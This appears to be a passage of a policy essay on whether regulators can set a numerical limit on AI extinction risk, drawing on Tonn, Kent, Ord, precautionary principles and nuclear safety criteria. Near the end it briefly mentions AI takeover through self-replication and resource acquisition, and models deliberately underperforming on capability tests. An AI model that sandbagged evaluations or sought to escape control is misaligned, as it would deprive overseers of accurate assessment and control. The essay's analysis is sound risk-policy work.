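A cost-benefit calculation depends on how much weight someone decides to give future people. Some writers start from that decision instead, arguing that people alive today have a duty to later generations to keep humanity going, and that a regulator can work out from this duty how much risk of extinction is too much. If they are right, the regulator can set a limit without borrowing one from another industry or forecasting what AI will be worth.

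In *Obligations to future generations and acceptable risks of human extinction*, the futurist Bruce Tonn (2009) calculated an acceptable risk of extinction from each of three duties to future generations. Tonn calls these duties the fairness, unfinished business and maintaining options criteria. All three results were at or below 10^-20, or one in a hundred billion billion.

### What a yearly risk adds up to

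If the chance of extinction is r every year, the chance that humanity survives T years is (1 − r)^T.

| Yearly risk | Chance of surviving 1,000 years | 1 million years | 1 billion years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | Almost none | Almost none |
| 1 in 1 million | 99.9% | 37% | Almost none |
| 1 in 1 billion | Over 99.99% | 99.9% | 37% |
| 1 in 100 billion | Over 99.99% | Over 99.99% | 99% |

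Earth should stay habitable for roughly another billion years, and a yearly extinction risk of 1 in 100 billion would give humanity a 99% chance of lasting that long. Tonn's figure, treated as a yearly limit, is a billion times stricter, so wanting humanity to survive for as long as Earth is habitable is not enough to justify it.

### Turning each duty into a number

The calculations below are reconstructions, not Tonn's own. Each starts from the plainest reading of a duty and shows what assumptions are needed to reach a limit as low as 10^-20 a year.

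Fairness could mean that later generations get at least as much protection as people alive now. The physicist Adrian Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, cites this principle from British guidance on nuclear waste. If people today accept a yearly extinction risk of 1 in 1 million, the same limit would apply to every later generation, but there would be only a 37% chance that anybody is alive in a million years. A stricter reading would limit the total risk across all generations to 1 in 1 million. Spread over a billion years, that is 10^-15 a year. A limit of 10^-20 a year would require spreading the risk over 100 trillion years, thousands of times the present age of the universe. The stricter reading also assumes that never being born is unfair to somebody, which many philosophers deny.

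The risk limit implied by a duty to finish humanity's business depends on how long the business takes and how certain its completion must be. Suppose that people today owe their successors a 99% chance of completing it. If it takes 10,000 years, the yearly limit is about 1 in 1 million. For the limit to be 10^-20, the work would have to take 10^18 years. The limit would also be 10^-20 if the work took a billion years and people owed their successors a chance of failure of no more than 1 in 100 billion. The idea of unfinished business doesn't specify either the length of the work or the required certainty.

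The duty to maintain options has no end date. Tonn and Tonn (2025), in *Medicine, Futures, and the Prevention of Human Extinction*, describe it as letting future generations explore their own paths through time and space. Extinction closes every path, and any constant yearly risk will eventually cause it, so the duty taken literally allows no risk. To justify a limit above zero, someone has to say how large the loss would be and how small a chance of it is negligible. If the loss is 10^20 possible lives, for example, a yearly risk of 10^-20 amounts to one expected life a year. The limit then depends on the size of the future, and estimates of that size vary enormously.

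### Compton's three in a million

The best-known limit on the risk of ending the world comes from the American atomic bomb project of the Second World War, where some scientists worried that a single explosion might ignite the atmosphere. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck described a conversation with Arthur Compton, who had led one of the project's laboratories. According to Buck, Compton would have stopped if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and the calculated chance was slightly less.

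The story is a doubtful record of the physics. AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* recounts that Hans Bethe, who ran the project's theoretical division, said in 1976 that there had never been any such probability and that ignition was impossible. Kent found nothing resembling a probability in the scientists' technical report. Through an intermediary, Bethe told Kent that Compton had made up the figure "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large.

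The interview is somewhat better evidence of what Compton thought acceptable. He lived for three years after it appeared and never disputed it, so Kent concludes that he probably did state the limit. But a limit that one man may have improvised is a poor basis for setting others, especially since he was helping to run the project.

The number of expected deaths the limit allows also depends heavily on whether future people are counted. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a risk of three in a million meant about 7,000 expected deaths. AI Impacts then adds future people, using an analysis that puts their number between 10^13 and 10^54. The same risk then amounts to 30 million expected deaths at the bottom of that range and 3 × 10^48 at the top. Compton thought losing the war to the Nazis would be better than running a real chance of ending humanity, so he presumably considered three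 in a million too small to count as a real chance.

AI Impacts also found one figure for AI. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, wrote that his limit "might be as high as" 2% if people learned the answers to humanity's greatest questions. That is more than 6,000 times Compton's limit, and amounts to about 160 million expected deaths among people now alive. Compton and Aaronson both weighed extinction against something they valued highly, but neither figure comes with a derivation that an AI regulator could check.

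### From a nuclear waste limit to 10^-22

Kent shows each step of a derivation. In 1999 some people feared that a new particle collider at Brookhaven, in the United States, might produce a kind of matter that would consume the Earth. Physicists calculated that the chance of a rapid catastrophe over the collider's ten-year life was below 2 × 10^-8, and called this safe. Kent pointed out that a risk at that bound of killing 6 billion people amounts to 120 expected deaths, and that nobody would have authorised an experiment certain to kill 120 members of the public.

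Kent then worked out a limit:

1. British rules for nuclear waste do not accept more than about a 1 in 1 million yearly chance of an accident that kills roughly five people.
2. An accident that killed everyone would kill about a billion times as many, so its yearly probability should be well below 10^-15.
3. If 10 billion people at a time could otherwise have lived on Earth for another billion years, extinction would also prevent 10^17 future lives. That is 10 million times the number of people alive, so the limit falls to 10^-22.

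Tonn's 10^-20 lies between these two limits. Kent's method would give roughly the same figure if humanity could otherwise expect to last several million years.

However, Kent's method starts from a risk tolerance for nuclear waste, and if that tolerance were a hundred times looser, Kent's limits would be too. A regulator who counts future people still has to borrow a limit, then divide it by an estimate of how many people could live. With the AI Impacts range of 10^13 to 10^54 future people, the limit could be anywhere from about 10^-18 to 10^-59 a year.

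Kent's calculation also leaves out benefits, and Kent accepts that this criticism is partly fair. A discovery at the collider might have had a tiny chance of saving many future lives, and even a tiny chance can be large compared with 10^-22. The same is true of AI, whose possible benefits to future people are much easier to imagine. The physicists had called the collider's risk negligible, and Kent replies that benefits could justify a risk but never make it negligible.

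### Natural extinction and added risk

People have always faced some risk of extinction from natural causes. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) estimates how high that risk could be by applying the survival formula to the past. Modern humans have existed for at least 200,000 years. If the yearly risk had been 1 in 14,000, the chance of surviving that long would have been about one in a million, so the natural risk is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000, the chance would have been one in ten, so the risk is probably lower than that too. The corresponding bound is 1 in 870,000 if we count from the origin of the genus *Homo*, two million years ago.

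One objection is that only a species that survived could do this calculation, so it can learn little from having survived. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested several models of this bias and found that it matters greatly only if early humans had almost no chance of developing science quickly, which they consider implausible.

These are upper bounds, so they don't prove that natural risk exceeds 10^-20. The risk from asteroids is better evidence. Kent puts the yearly chance that an asteroid 10 kilometres wide wipes out humanity at about 10^-8 to 10^-9. Even if the lower figure were a million times too high, the risk would still be 100,000 times Tonn's limit.

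If the limit applies to total risk, humanity has therefore exceeded it for its entire existence. In *Human extinction risk and uncertainty*, Tonn and Stiefel (2014) describe six levels of action that societies could take when the risk of extinction is too high, from doing nothing to an extreme war footing, in which countries organise their economies around reducing the risk. The right level depends on upper and lower estimates of the risk over 1,000 years and on which obligations to future generations people accept. This is more useful than a threshold alone, because it lets the response depend on the evidence. But societies would always be above a threshold of 10^-20, so knowing that they had exceeded it would not help them choose a level.

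The limit makes more sense if it applies only to risk that people add. Nobody is at fault for an asteroid they could not stop, but a developer chooses to release a model. Some people in the collider debate proposed a more lenient rule, which would accept any artificial risk smaller than the risk from asteroids. Kent objects that natural dangers don't normally excuse anyone who imposes an avoidable danger on others. An industry that killed 10,000 unwilling people a year could not defend itself by pointing out that far more people die of natural causes. Hansson makes the same objection to accepting a risk merely because it is smaller than another, and it is equally strong here.

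But a limit on added risk can conflict with the duty to future generations behind it, because someone trying to keep humanity alive should care about total risk. Suppose an AI system added a 10^-12 yearly risk of extinction but helped astronomers halve a yearly asteroid extinction risk of 10^-9. Total risk would fall by almost half a billionth a year, making future generations more likely to exist. The system would still exceed a limit of 10^-20 by a factor of 100 million.

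No developer could show that it had met such a limit, either. Physicists had unusually good evidence about the collider, because cosmic rays have been producing similar collisions throughout the universe for billions of years. In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) used the late formation of the Earth to argue that natural processes sterilise a habitable planet at most about once per billion years. The Brookhaven physicists had suggested that natural collisions are at least 1,000 times as likely as colliders to trigger such a disaster, so the yearly risk from colliders is at most 10^-12, which Tegmark and Bostrom call "reassuringly small". That bound is still 100 million times too high to show that the risk is below 10^-20.

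There are no comparable natural experiments for frontier AI. The chance that a safety analysis of an AI model contains a mistake is surely far greater than 10^-20, so a regulator who enforced Tonn's figure would in practice ban any model that could conceivably cause extinction. Some people want such a ban, but they need to defend it as a ban rather than as a risk limit.

### Whether extinction wrongs the unborn

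The difference between Kent's 10^-15 and 10^-22 comes entirely from counting lives that would never begin. Kent says this loss would fall on both the people deprived of existence and the people deprived of descendants, but concedes that each claim raises difficulties.

The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns denies that human extinction would harm people who are never born. *What's Wrong with Human Extinction?* (2017) applies contractualism, the view that an act is wrong if somebody could reasonably reject every principle that would permit it. People who will exist can object to what others do to them. But if humanity dies out, the people who would have come later never exist, so they cannot object. Extinction can still wrong those alive at the time, by killing them early or by making them live in dread of it.

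On this view, an AI that killed everyone would do a terrible wrong to 8 billion people, but the loss of later generations would not add to that wrong. The limit would then be no stricter than about Kent's 10^-15. The view also implies that a generation that freely chose to have no children would wrong nobody. Some people will find this easy to accept, while others will see it as a reason to reject the view.

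Kent suggests testing people's views by asking them to compare a disaster that kills almost everyone but leaves the planet habitable with one that kills everyone. The number of deaths is nearly the same, so anyone who thinks the second is far worse must care about something besides those deaths. Kent thought too few people had considered the question for anyone to know the majority view.

In *On the Survival of Humanity* (2017), Johann Frick argues that humanity is valuable for its own sake, as a species or a great work of art may be, and that this gives people a reason to keep it in existence that doesn't depend on counting future lives. Similarly, someone can want to save the last tigers without adding up the happiness of all the tigers that might be born. Frick can therefore agree with Finneron-Burns that the unborn have no complaint and still think that extinction is much worse than the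 deaths it involves.

Samuel Scheffler grounds a reason to care about future generations in the lives of people alive now. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), he asks readers to imagine that they will live a normal lifespan but the Earth will be destroyed 30 days after they die. He thinks many people would lose motivation for much of what they do. A cancer researcher might see little point in work that will not produce results for decades, and the same could be true of someone writing a novel or improving a school. If so, people alive now have a stake in the survival of later generations.

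I find no number in either argument that a regulator could use.

Neither Frick's reason nor Scheffler's grows stronger in proportion to the number of future people, so neither supports Kent's last step, from 10^-15 to 10^-22. They support a stricter limit than the deaths alone would justify, but not any particular limit.

Even someone who counts future lives has to decide whether those lives will be good. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, points out that the importance of preventing extinction may depend on how good humanity's survival would be. The value of survival could even be negative. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh, in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, discuss an argument that gives extra weight to the most risk-averse of the people affected, and that might imply we should hasten extinction. They reject it, partly because our choices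 affect which people will exist, which makes it hard to say whose attitudes to risk should count. Still, the argument gives us reason not to assume that concern for future people always leads to a stricter limit on extinction risk.

### A budget for the whole future

Toby Ord, a philosopher who gives great weight to future generations, does not ask for anything like 10^-20 today. In *The Precipice* (2020), he puts the chance of an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or any other permanent loss of humanity's potential, at one in six over the next hundred years. In a passage quoted in *What is existential security?*, he calls zero risk an impossible target. He wants humanity to reduce this century's risk to a very low level and then keep lowering it, so that the total stays within a "strict risk budget" for the entire future.

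This avoids the main problem with a constant limit, because total risk can stay small forever if the yearly risk keeps falling. But the budget doesn't determine this century's share. Suppose the total is 10%. Spreading it evenly over a billion years allows a yearly risk of about 1 in 10 billion. If each century is instead allotted half of what is left, this century gets 5%, or about 1 in 2,000 a year. The second schedule is about 5 million times looser for people alive now, although future generations as a whole face the same total risk. A 5% risk from AI would use up this century's share, leaving nothing for nuclear war or engineered pandemics.

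In *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), David Thorstad argues that high estimates of extinction risk do not make reducing that risk more valuable. He starts with a simple model in which every century is equally valuable and carries the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is then (1 − r)/r centuries, or four centuries if the risk is 20% a century. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth a tenth of one century whatever the value of r, because a higher risk makes the cut larger but leaves less future to save.

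Adding four centuries with 10 billion lives each to Kent's calculation would raise the number of lives at stake from 10 billion to 50 billion. This would tighten the limit from 10^-15 to about 2 × 10^-16, which is still far less strict than 10^-22.

Economists have long reasoned similarly. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, notes that they commonly discount the future because everybody might be dead by then. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) finds that the risk of human extinction makes people more impatient in every scenario it considers. Their own mortality can also make them impatient, but having children can at least partly offset that effect. Impatient people care less about the distant future, so acknowledging the risk of extinction can weaken their incentive to reduce it.

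Thorstad's result depends heavily on the risk staying high. Suppose instead that humanity has a five in six chance of surviving this century and afterwards faces a yearly risk of only 1 in 1 billion. It can then expect to survive for about 500 million of the next billion years, and Kent's method gives a limit of about 2 × 10^-22. The two forecasts start with similar risk this century, but the limits differ by a factor of a million. Anyone who cites both the dangers of this century and the vast number of future people therefore has to explain why the risk will fall.

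## Fixed ceilings on catastrophic risk whatever the benefit

Some gambles seem wrong even when the expected benefit outweighs the expected harm. On the life expectancies in Bostrom's simplest model, killing 97% of humanity so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years would raise the average from 40 years to 42. Most people would refuse that deal, and many would refuse it however long the survivors lived. A precautionary ceiling turns this reaction into a rule by setting an absolute limit on risk, based on how severe or irreversible the harm would be, whatever the benefits. A regulator using one would not need to forecast what AI will be worth or how many people will ever live, but would still have to decide how high to set it.

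### Two versions of the precautionary principle

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* quotes two official statements of the idea that it is better to be safe than sorry. Under the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. About 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists drew up the stronger Wingspread statement in 1998. It calls for precautions even where cause and effect are not fully established, and it puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

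The Rio version rules out scientific uncertainty as a reason for doing nothing, but it sets no ceiling on risk, and it still allows costs to count because it calls only for "cost-effective" measures. The Wingspread version comes closer to a ceiling. However, *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein 2003) argues that inaction creates risks too, so a strong principle forbids inaction, strict regulation and everything in between. If a company withholds a model that would have found new drugs, some people will die for lack of them. Read literally, the Wingspread statement counts against withholding the model as well as releasing it, so a usable rule has to settle which danger matters more.

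### Choosing the least bad worst case

Maximin settles it by looking only at worst outcomes. The rule is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

Suppose a company has finished a model that is very good at biology. It can release the model now or spend a year on safeguards that would prevent any misuse. Releasing it now would save 50,000 lives through new drugs if the model is harmless, but if it isn't, somebody will use it to start an epidemic.

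| | Model is harmless | Model enables an epidemic |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | 50,000 lives saved | 100 million deaths |
| Wait a year | No change | No change |

Under maximin the company waits, even if the chance of an epidemic is one in a trillion. Someone who counted expected deaths would release the model if that chance were below about 1 in 2,000.

That is too cautious for a general rule. In *A core precautionary principle* (2006), which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore restricts maximin to decisions that meet four conditions, drawing on John Rawls:

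1. Knowledge of how likely the outcomes are is impossible, or at best extremely insecure.
2. The decision-makers care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
4. The outcomes are realistic, so that only credible threats count.

Gardiner thinks this principle explains why people sensibly buy insurance. Disputes about climate policy, in his view, are mostly about whether the conditions hold.

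The biology model meets the first and third conditions, since nobody has a reliable probability and 100 million deaths are unacceptable. The second condition, that people care little about the gains they would forgo, is more doubtful, because the 50,000 people who would die during the wait care a great deal about an early release. A slightly better chatbot would easily meet it. Gardiner's principle therefore supports a strict limit for some AI systems and not for others, depending on their benefits, which a ceiling was supposed to ignore. Reading the second condition to mean that some outcomes are so bad that no gain can outweigh them would avoid this problem, but it would assume what a defender of ceilings needs to show.

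The fourth condition reintroduces probability. The philosopher Jeroen Hopster notes that scholars of the principle all seem to require that a threat be a realistic possibility. To apply the principle, then, a regulator must know too little to estimate the probability but enough to call the threat realistic. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) describes the same difficulty in deciding whether to protect AI systems that may be sentient. If precaution applies only above some probability, and nobody can tell whether a system exceeds it, nobody can apply the principle with confidence. The bioethicist David Resnik proposes judging threats by plausibility instead, using scientific criteria such as coherence and analogy with earlier cases. This works fairly well for an engineered epidemic, because natural epidemics are common, but less well for threats without precedent.

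Buchak (2023), in *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments*, distinguishes two reasons to concentrate on the worst case. The first is that people who can't assign precise probabilities should decide as if the probabilities were unfavourable. The second, which Buchak considers the better foundation, is that people may reasonably give extra weight to bad outcomes even when they know the odds. The second is also a more durable basis for an AI risk ceiling, because a ceiling justified only by not knowing the probabilities loses its basis once evaluators learn to measure the risk.

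But aversion to risk comes in degrees. In Jones's simple formula, a tenfold rise in consumption justified up to a 13% chance of extinction at a risk aversion of 2. If people weight the good outcome by the square of its probability, the break-even risk falls to 6.7%, and with the cube it falls to 4.5%. The limit is zero only for someone who gives the worst case all the weight. For anyone else, it depends on how cautious they choose to be.

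### Precautions that still have a price

Sunstein's objection was to the strong principle, not to all precaution. In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006), he argues that a government facing a possible catastrophe is right to guard against the worst that could happen. He gives three grounds:

- People sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of a truly catastrophic loss.
- Politicians may delay without justification when precautions cost money now and pay off only in the distant future.
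- Risk, where people know the probabilities, differs from uncertainty, where they don't.

Under this principle, regulators still weigh the harm from waiting, so they could decide either way on the biology model. At a 1 in 10,000 chance of an epidemic, releasing the model causes 10,000 expected deaths, fewer than the 50,000 that waiting would cause. A regulator who counted catastrophic deaths ten times over, as a sort of insurance premium, would get 100,000 and make the company wait. At 1 in 10 million, even a hundredfold premium would not justify the wait. Sunstein's principle corrects common errors in cost-benefit analysis but does not replace the analysis with a fixed ceiling on risk.

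Henry Shue (2015), in *Uncertainty as the Reason for Action*, sets out conditions that are together sufficient for prompt and vigorous action against climate change:

1. **Massive loss.** The possible losses are massive.
2. **Threshold likelihood.** The losses are significantly likely, even if nobody can give a precise probability, because scientists understand the mechanism well and the conditions for it are accumulating.
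3. **Non-excessive cost.** Prevention does not cost too much.

Once a disaster meets that minimal likelihood, Shue thinks people should ignore its probability altogether. Not knowing the probability is no reason to think it is small. He thinks people should push the chance of disaster "as close as possible to zero", and stop only when further reductions would cost an inordinate amount or when there is compelling evidence that the probability is low.

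The biology model plausibly meets the first two conditions. The mechanism is simple enough, since somebody could learn from the model how to make and spread a pathogen, and the conditions for it accumulate as models get better at biology. If the safeguards took two weeks, Shue's test would clearly require them. If they took a year in which 50,000 people died, it would depend on whether that loss is inordinate, and Shue concedes that more needs to be said about how to decide this.

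Loss of control over an AI system is a harder case for Shue's test because experts disagree about the mechanism. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law article on states' duty to regulate AI as a precaution, distinguishes threats whose likelihood is unclear from threats whose existence scientists dispute, and it puts extinction from AI in the second group. The article concludes that precaution could still apply, but Shue's conditions would require the dispute about the mechanism to be resolved first.

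Shue's best reason for not waiting is that the last chance to prevent a disaster can come long before the disaster. In 2007 the UN's climate panel thought the West Antarctic ice sheet was unlikely to collapse this century. By 2014 researchers had found that the collapse was already irreversible, though it would probably take two or three centuries. A company faces a similar problem when it publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), because it can't recall the copies if someone later discovers a dangerous use.

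### Ceilings proposed for AI

In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), the philosopher Huw Price proposes, as a slogan for risk management, that the bigger the potential damage, the lower the bar for taking a risk seriously. Price was responding to a *Nature* editorial that dismissed talk of existential risk from AI as fearmongering. On this principle, setting such a risk aside requires far better evidence than investigating it.

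Besides a low bar for taking a risk seriously, Price suggests a limit on accepting one. Commercial airlines make about 100,000 flights a day and have perhaps three serious accidents a year, or about one per 10 million flights. Price calls this rate a "very crude upper bound" on acceptable risk from species-threatening AI.

This limit is borrowed from aviation, and it is unclear what would count as a flight for AI. The limit is strict if a flight corresponds to the release of a new model, but if it corresponds to a conversation, a service with a billion conversations a day could cause a hundred catastrophes a day without exceeding the limit. The figure also doesn't account for how many people a catastrophe would kill. If a typical crash kills 100 people, an event that killed everyone would be 80 million times as deadly, and reducing the limit by that factor gives roughly 10^-15, the same as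 Kent's first limit. Price would presumably accept a stricter figure, since the proposal is only an upper bound, but the slogan doesn't determine how much stricter.

*Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) starts with a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising drawbridge. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would decline, and Häggström thinks AI companies have even more reason for restraint, because they risk eight billion lives without asking anyone's permission.

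Aaronson called a 2% risk acceptable, but Häggström says only that his limit is far above 10^-30 and far below the current risk, which he puts in double-digit percentages. A one in a million chance of killing everyone amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, which he calls "an awful lot of corpses" for a single product. But he doesn't treat this calculation as decisive, because decision theorists disagree about multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses.

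Häggström also shows why a ceiling must specify what it applies to. If a 2% risk of extinction were acceptable for each new model, it would be acceptable for every later release by every company, and after 35 releases at that risk humanity would more likely than not be extinct.

A 2026 proposal would ban, worldwide, any new AI system with more than a one in a million chance of taking over and causing extinction or something comparably bad. Independent evaluators would have to be at least 99.9999% confident that a system would not do so. The risk allowed per system is much lower than 2%, but a thousand systems at the limit would still carry a total risk of about 1 in 1,000. The proposal does not show how the figure was derived. It is supported mainly by the judgement that even a one in a million chance seems too high, which would justify a lower limit just as well.

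*Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, which Collman, Rogero and Brewer wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, examines what developers would have to know before they could claim to be under any ceiling. The institute argues that superintelligent AI would probably be disastrous. The paper reviewed frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and found that none stated a risk tolerance or provided for estimating probabilities. Instead, the companies listed the dangers they could foresee and guarded against those. Anthropic, for instance, left highly persuasive AI out of its commitments because it did not yet sufficiently understand the capability. Collman and colleagues reply that Anthropic would need evidence of a low risk to justify the omission.

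A ceiling on total risk has to cover dangers that nobody has listed, so this gap matters wherever the ceiling is set. But Collman and colleagues want developers to estimate the total risk and halt when it exceeds the expected benefits, so someone could accept their whole criticism and still reject a ceiling that ignores benefits.

### Why the number is hard to avoid

Zero is the only limit that needs no derivation, but it is unworkable because it would forbid nearly everything, including any alternative the regulator chose. Häggström points out that even crossing a street carries some chance of starting a chain of events that ends in global catastrophe. In Sarajevo in 1914, a wrong turn and a chance meeting helped to start a world war.

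Any ceiling above zero needs a reason for its level. Price takes a figure from aviation, the 2026 proposal asserts one, and Häggström declines to give one. Tonn derives a limit of 10^-20, but from assumptions about the future that few people share. The argument for having a ceiling, that some harms are too terrible to trade for benefits, is equally compatible with one in a thousand and one in a billion. By itself, it therefore leaves a regulator without a defensible basis for choosing a number, as the critics of borrowed limits said.

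Waiting also carries risks. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* compares building superintelligence to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal". A patient with a fatal illness might sensibly accept a 5% chance of dying in surgery, whereas a taxi passenger who refuses the jump loses five minutes. If the surgery comparison is right, a ceiling of one in a million could rule out the operation and leave the patient to die of the illness.

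Bostrom's argument is only partly right. Surgeons ask for consent, and humanity would mostly survive without the operation, although the people alive now would not. His models also favour waiting when safety work is quickly reducing the risk. The paper leaves out the aim of minimising extinction risk for its own sake, which motivates many ceilings. Still, a defender of ceilings who cares about catastrophe can't ignore catastrophes that AI might prevent. Suppose a natural epidemic could also kill 100 million people during the company's year of waiting, and the biology model would have stopped it. The worst cases of both options would then be equally bad, so maximin would no longer favour waiting.

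### Getting by without an exact figure

One reply is that a cap only has to exclude the clear cases. A voting age of 18 is somewhat arbitrary, but it doesn't follow that five-year-olds should vote. A 10% chance that a model kills everyone exceeds every ceiling from Aaronson's 2% down to Tonn's 10^-20, so a regulator can forbid that model without choosing among them.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the lack of a precise number rules out any limit. But it works only if people agree that the risk is high, and public estimates of AI risk differ enormously. If the estimated risk were 1 in 10,000, the decision would depend on the exact limit, since Aaronson's would permit the model and the one in a million limit would forbid it.

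Another reply is to ban specified capabilities instead of limiting the probability of catastrophe. Shue supports this strategy with the example of a placid man who never punches anyone unless they call him fat. People can avoid a punch by not mentioning his weight, without knowing how likely a punch would otherwise be. Shue applies the point to carbon emissions, which appear to be necessary for several climate disasters. Similarly, if an AI takeover requires a model that can copy itself to other computers and acquire resources, banning models with those abilities would prevent a takeover without anyone having to estimate its probability.

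The ban has to target something the disaster requires, and evaluators have to be able to detect it. Collman and colleagues note that tests show only the least a model can do, because users may later get more out of it, and that a capable model may deliberately underperform. A regulator also has to decide how much help is too much, because most biology models help with pathogens a little. That decision implies a tolerance for risk, just as developers' thresholds do. But a regulator may find this limit easier to defend, because evaluators can compare a model's help with a textbook's, whereas nobody can observe a one in a million chance of extinction.

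A ban on a broad category avoids that choice of level but creates disputes over what the category should include. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle*, would reserve precaution for a limited set of cases. They would severely limit genetically modified organisms because they see a public risk of global harm, but they consider the harm from nuclear energy comparatively limited and better understood. Many people fear nuclear power more, and opponents of the limits would deny that modified crops threaten global harm.

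Assigning the burden of proof can also partly replace a numerical limit. When nobody can estimate a risk, whoever has to prove their case loses, so no threshold is needed to decide the outcome. Price gives the example of the space shuttle *Challenger*. The night before its launch in January 1986, engineers at the company that supplied its booster rockets warned that cold could make the seals fail. NASA officials challenged the warning, the company's managers overruled their engineers, and seven people died. If managers had needed to show that a launch in the cold was safe, the shuttle would have stayed on the ground. They had little basis for confidence, because NASA's management aimed for a risk of 1 in 100,000 while its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100.

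Häggström would put the same burden on AI developers, requiring them to show convincingly before deployment that the risk is small. He recalls that OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023 with a report in which it described the model as "probably not yet capable" of replicating itself and gathering resources, and called for further research. That assurance would not meet any serious burden of proof.

A burden of proof still needs a standard, though. If the standard is a one in a million chance of failure, a developer relying on tests alone would need about three million independent tests without failure to be 95% confident of meeting it. The tests would also have to resemble real use, and Häggström argues that no finite number of them can cover every situation a model will face. A developer could meet the standard for a weak model by showing that it lacks the abilities a catastrophe would require,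 but the standard would probably amount to a ban on models that have those abilities.

Criminal courts require the prosecution to prove guilt "beyond reasonable doubt" because convicting an innocent person is so bad, and they do not express that standard as a number. A panel of evaluators could apply a similar standard to AI, and it would at least base its decisions on evidence about the model under review instead of a limit written for airliners. But jurors disagree about how much doubt is reasonable, and safety panels would too. One panel might approve a model that another would reject, and a developer could not know beforehand how much evidence it needed.

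## Adopting the strictest existing standard

A regulator who can't derive a limit on AI risk can still point to the limits that society already enforces. If a government forbids more than a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of an accident that kills hundreds of people, it seems inconsistent to allow a greater chance of one that kills everyone. Levelling up, which means applying the strictest existing standard everywhere, removes such inconsistencies.

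The argument runs from a lesser harm to a greater one:

1. Society permits at most a probability X of the lesser harm.
2. The greater harm is worse, and nothing else about it, such as larger benefits, willing victims or costlier safeguards, justifies more tolerance.
3. Society therefore can't consistently permit more than X for the greater harm.

This approach uses a reactor limit only as an upper bound, so it needs less justification than copying the limit would. Someone who copies the limit has to show that it is the right level for AI, but an upper bound would still hold even if the right level were a thousand times lower.

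The existing limit doesn't have to be right for this argument to work. Suppose the mayor of the depot's town chose the chlorine limit by tossing a coin. As long as the town stands by that limit for a tank that could kill 1,000 people, it can't easily justify a looser one for a tank that could kill all 10,000 residents. This answers the objection that a limit with an accidental origin gives nobody a reason to adopt it elsewhere, because the town's own refusal to accept more risk supplies the reason.

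The second premise is the weak one because it compares risks without their benefits, which Hansson counts as a fallacy. Suppose a reactor supplies a million people and its worst accident would kill 100. An AI system that served all 8 billion people, and could kill them all, would have 8,000 times as many users but put 80 million times as many lives at risk. At the same probability of disaster, each person would have to gain 10,000 times as much from the AI as from the reactor for the ratio of benefits to expected deaths to be the same. If the reactor's worst accident would kill 10,000 people, a hundredfold gain would be enough, which an AI that cured most diseases might offer but a slightly better chatbot would not.

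### Russell's figure

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, bases the argument on nuclear power. In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks*, Whitworth quotes his reasoning that if an acceptable chance of a meltdown is one in ten million a year, an acceptable chance of extinction has to be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. Russell concluded that current AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow.

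His figures vary. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), he asks companies to prove that they can reduce the yearly risk of losing control of AI to one in 100 million, which he describes as in line with the requirements for reactors. He told a Munich conference, according to Koch in *Germansplaining*, that people accept a one in a million yearly risk of a meltdown and might accept a one in 100 million risk of extinction. In January 2026, he told Handelsblatt that the acceptable risk of extinction would presumably be zero.

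Estimates of the excess vary too. The phrase "100,000 to a million times too dangerous" implies that AI now carries a yearly extinction risk of about 1 in 1,000. In Munich, Russell put the excess at a factor of ten million because he started from some chief executives' estimate of one in ten. Both could be right if the one in ten is a total risk, which comes to about 1 in 1,000 a year when spread over a century.

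### What nuclear regulators accept

*Safety Goals and Risk Metrics in Probabilistic Safety Assessment* (Gordon, Dang and Roewekamp, 2026) reports a survey of more than twenty regulators and technical organisations. The criteria in the survey depend heavily on which event they cover.

| Event | Range of criteria, per year |
|---|---|
| Damage to a reactor's core | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1 million per reactor |
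| Large release of radiation | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 million per reactor |
| Accident that kills 100 people (UK only) | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 million per site |

No country in the survey has a core damage criterion as strict as Russell's 1 in 10 million for a meltdown. The common benchmark is 1 in 100,000, and the strictest binding limit, in the Netherlands, is 1 in 1 million. Regulators in Belgium, Germany, Spain and Sweden set no numerical criteria. Reactors have done much worse than any of these figures. The accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima melted five cores in roughly 20,000 reactor-years worldwide, or one core per 4,000 reactor-years.

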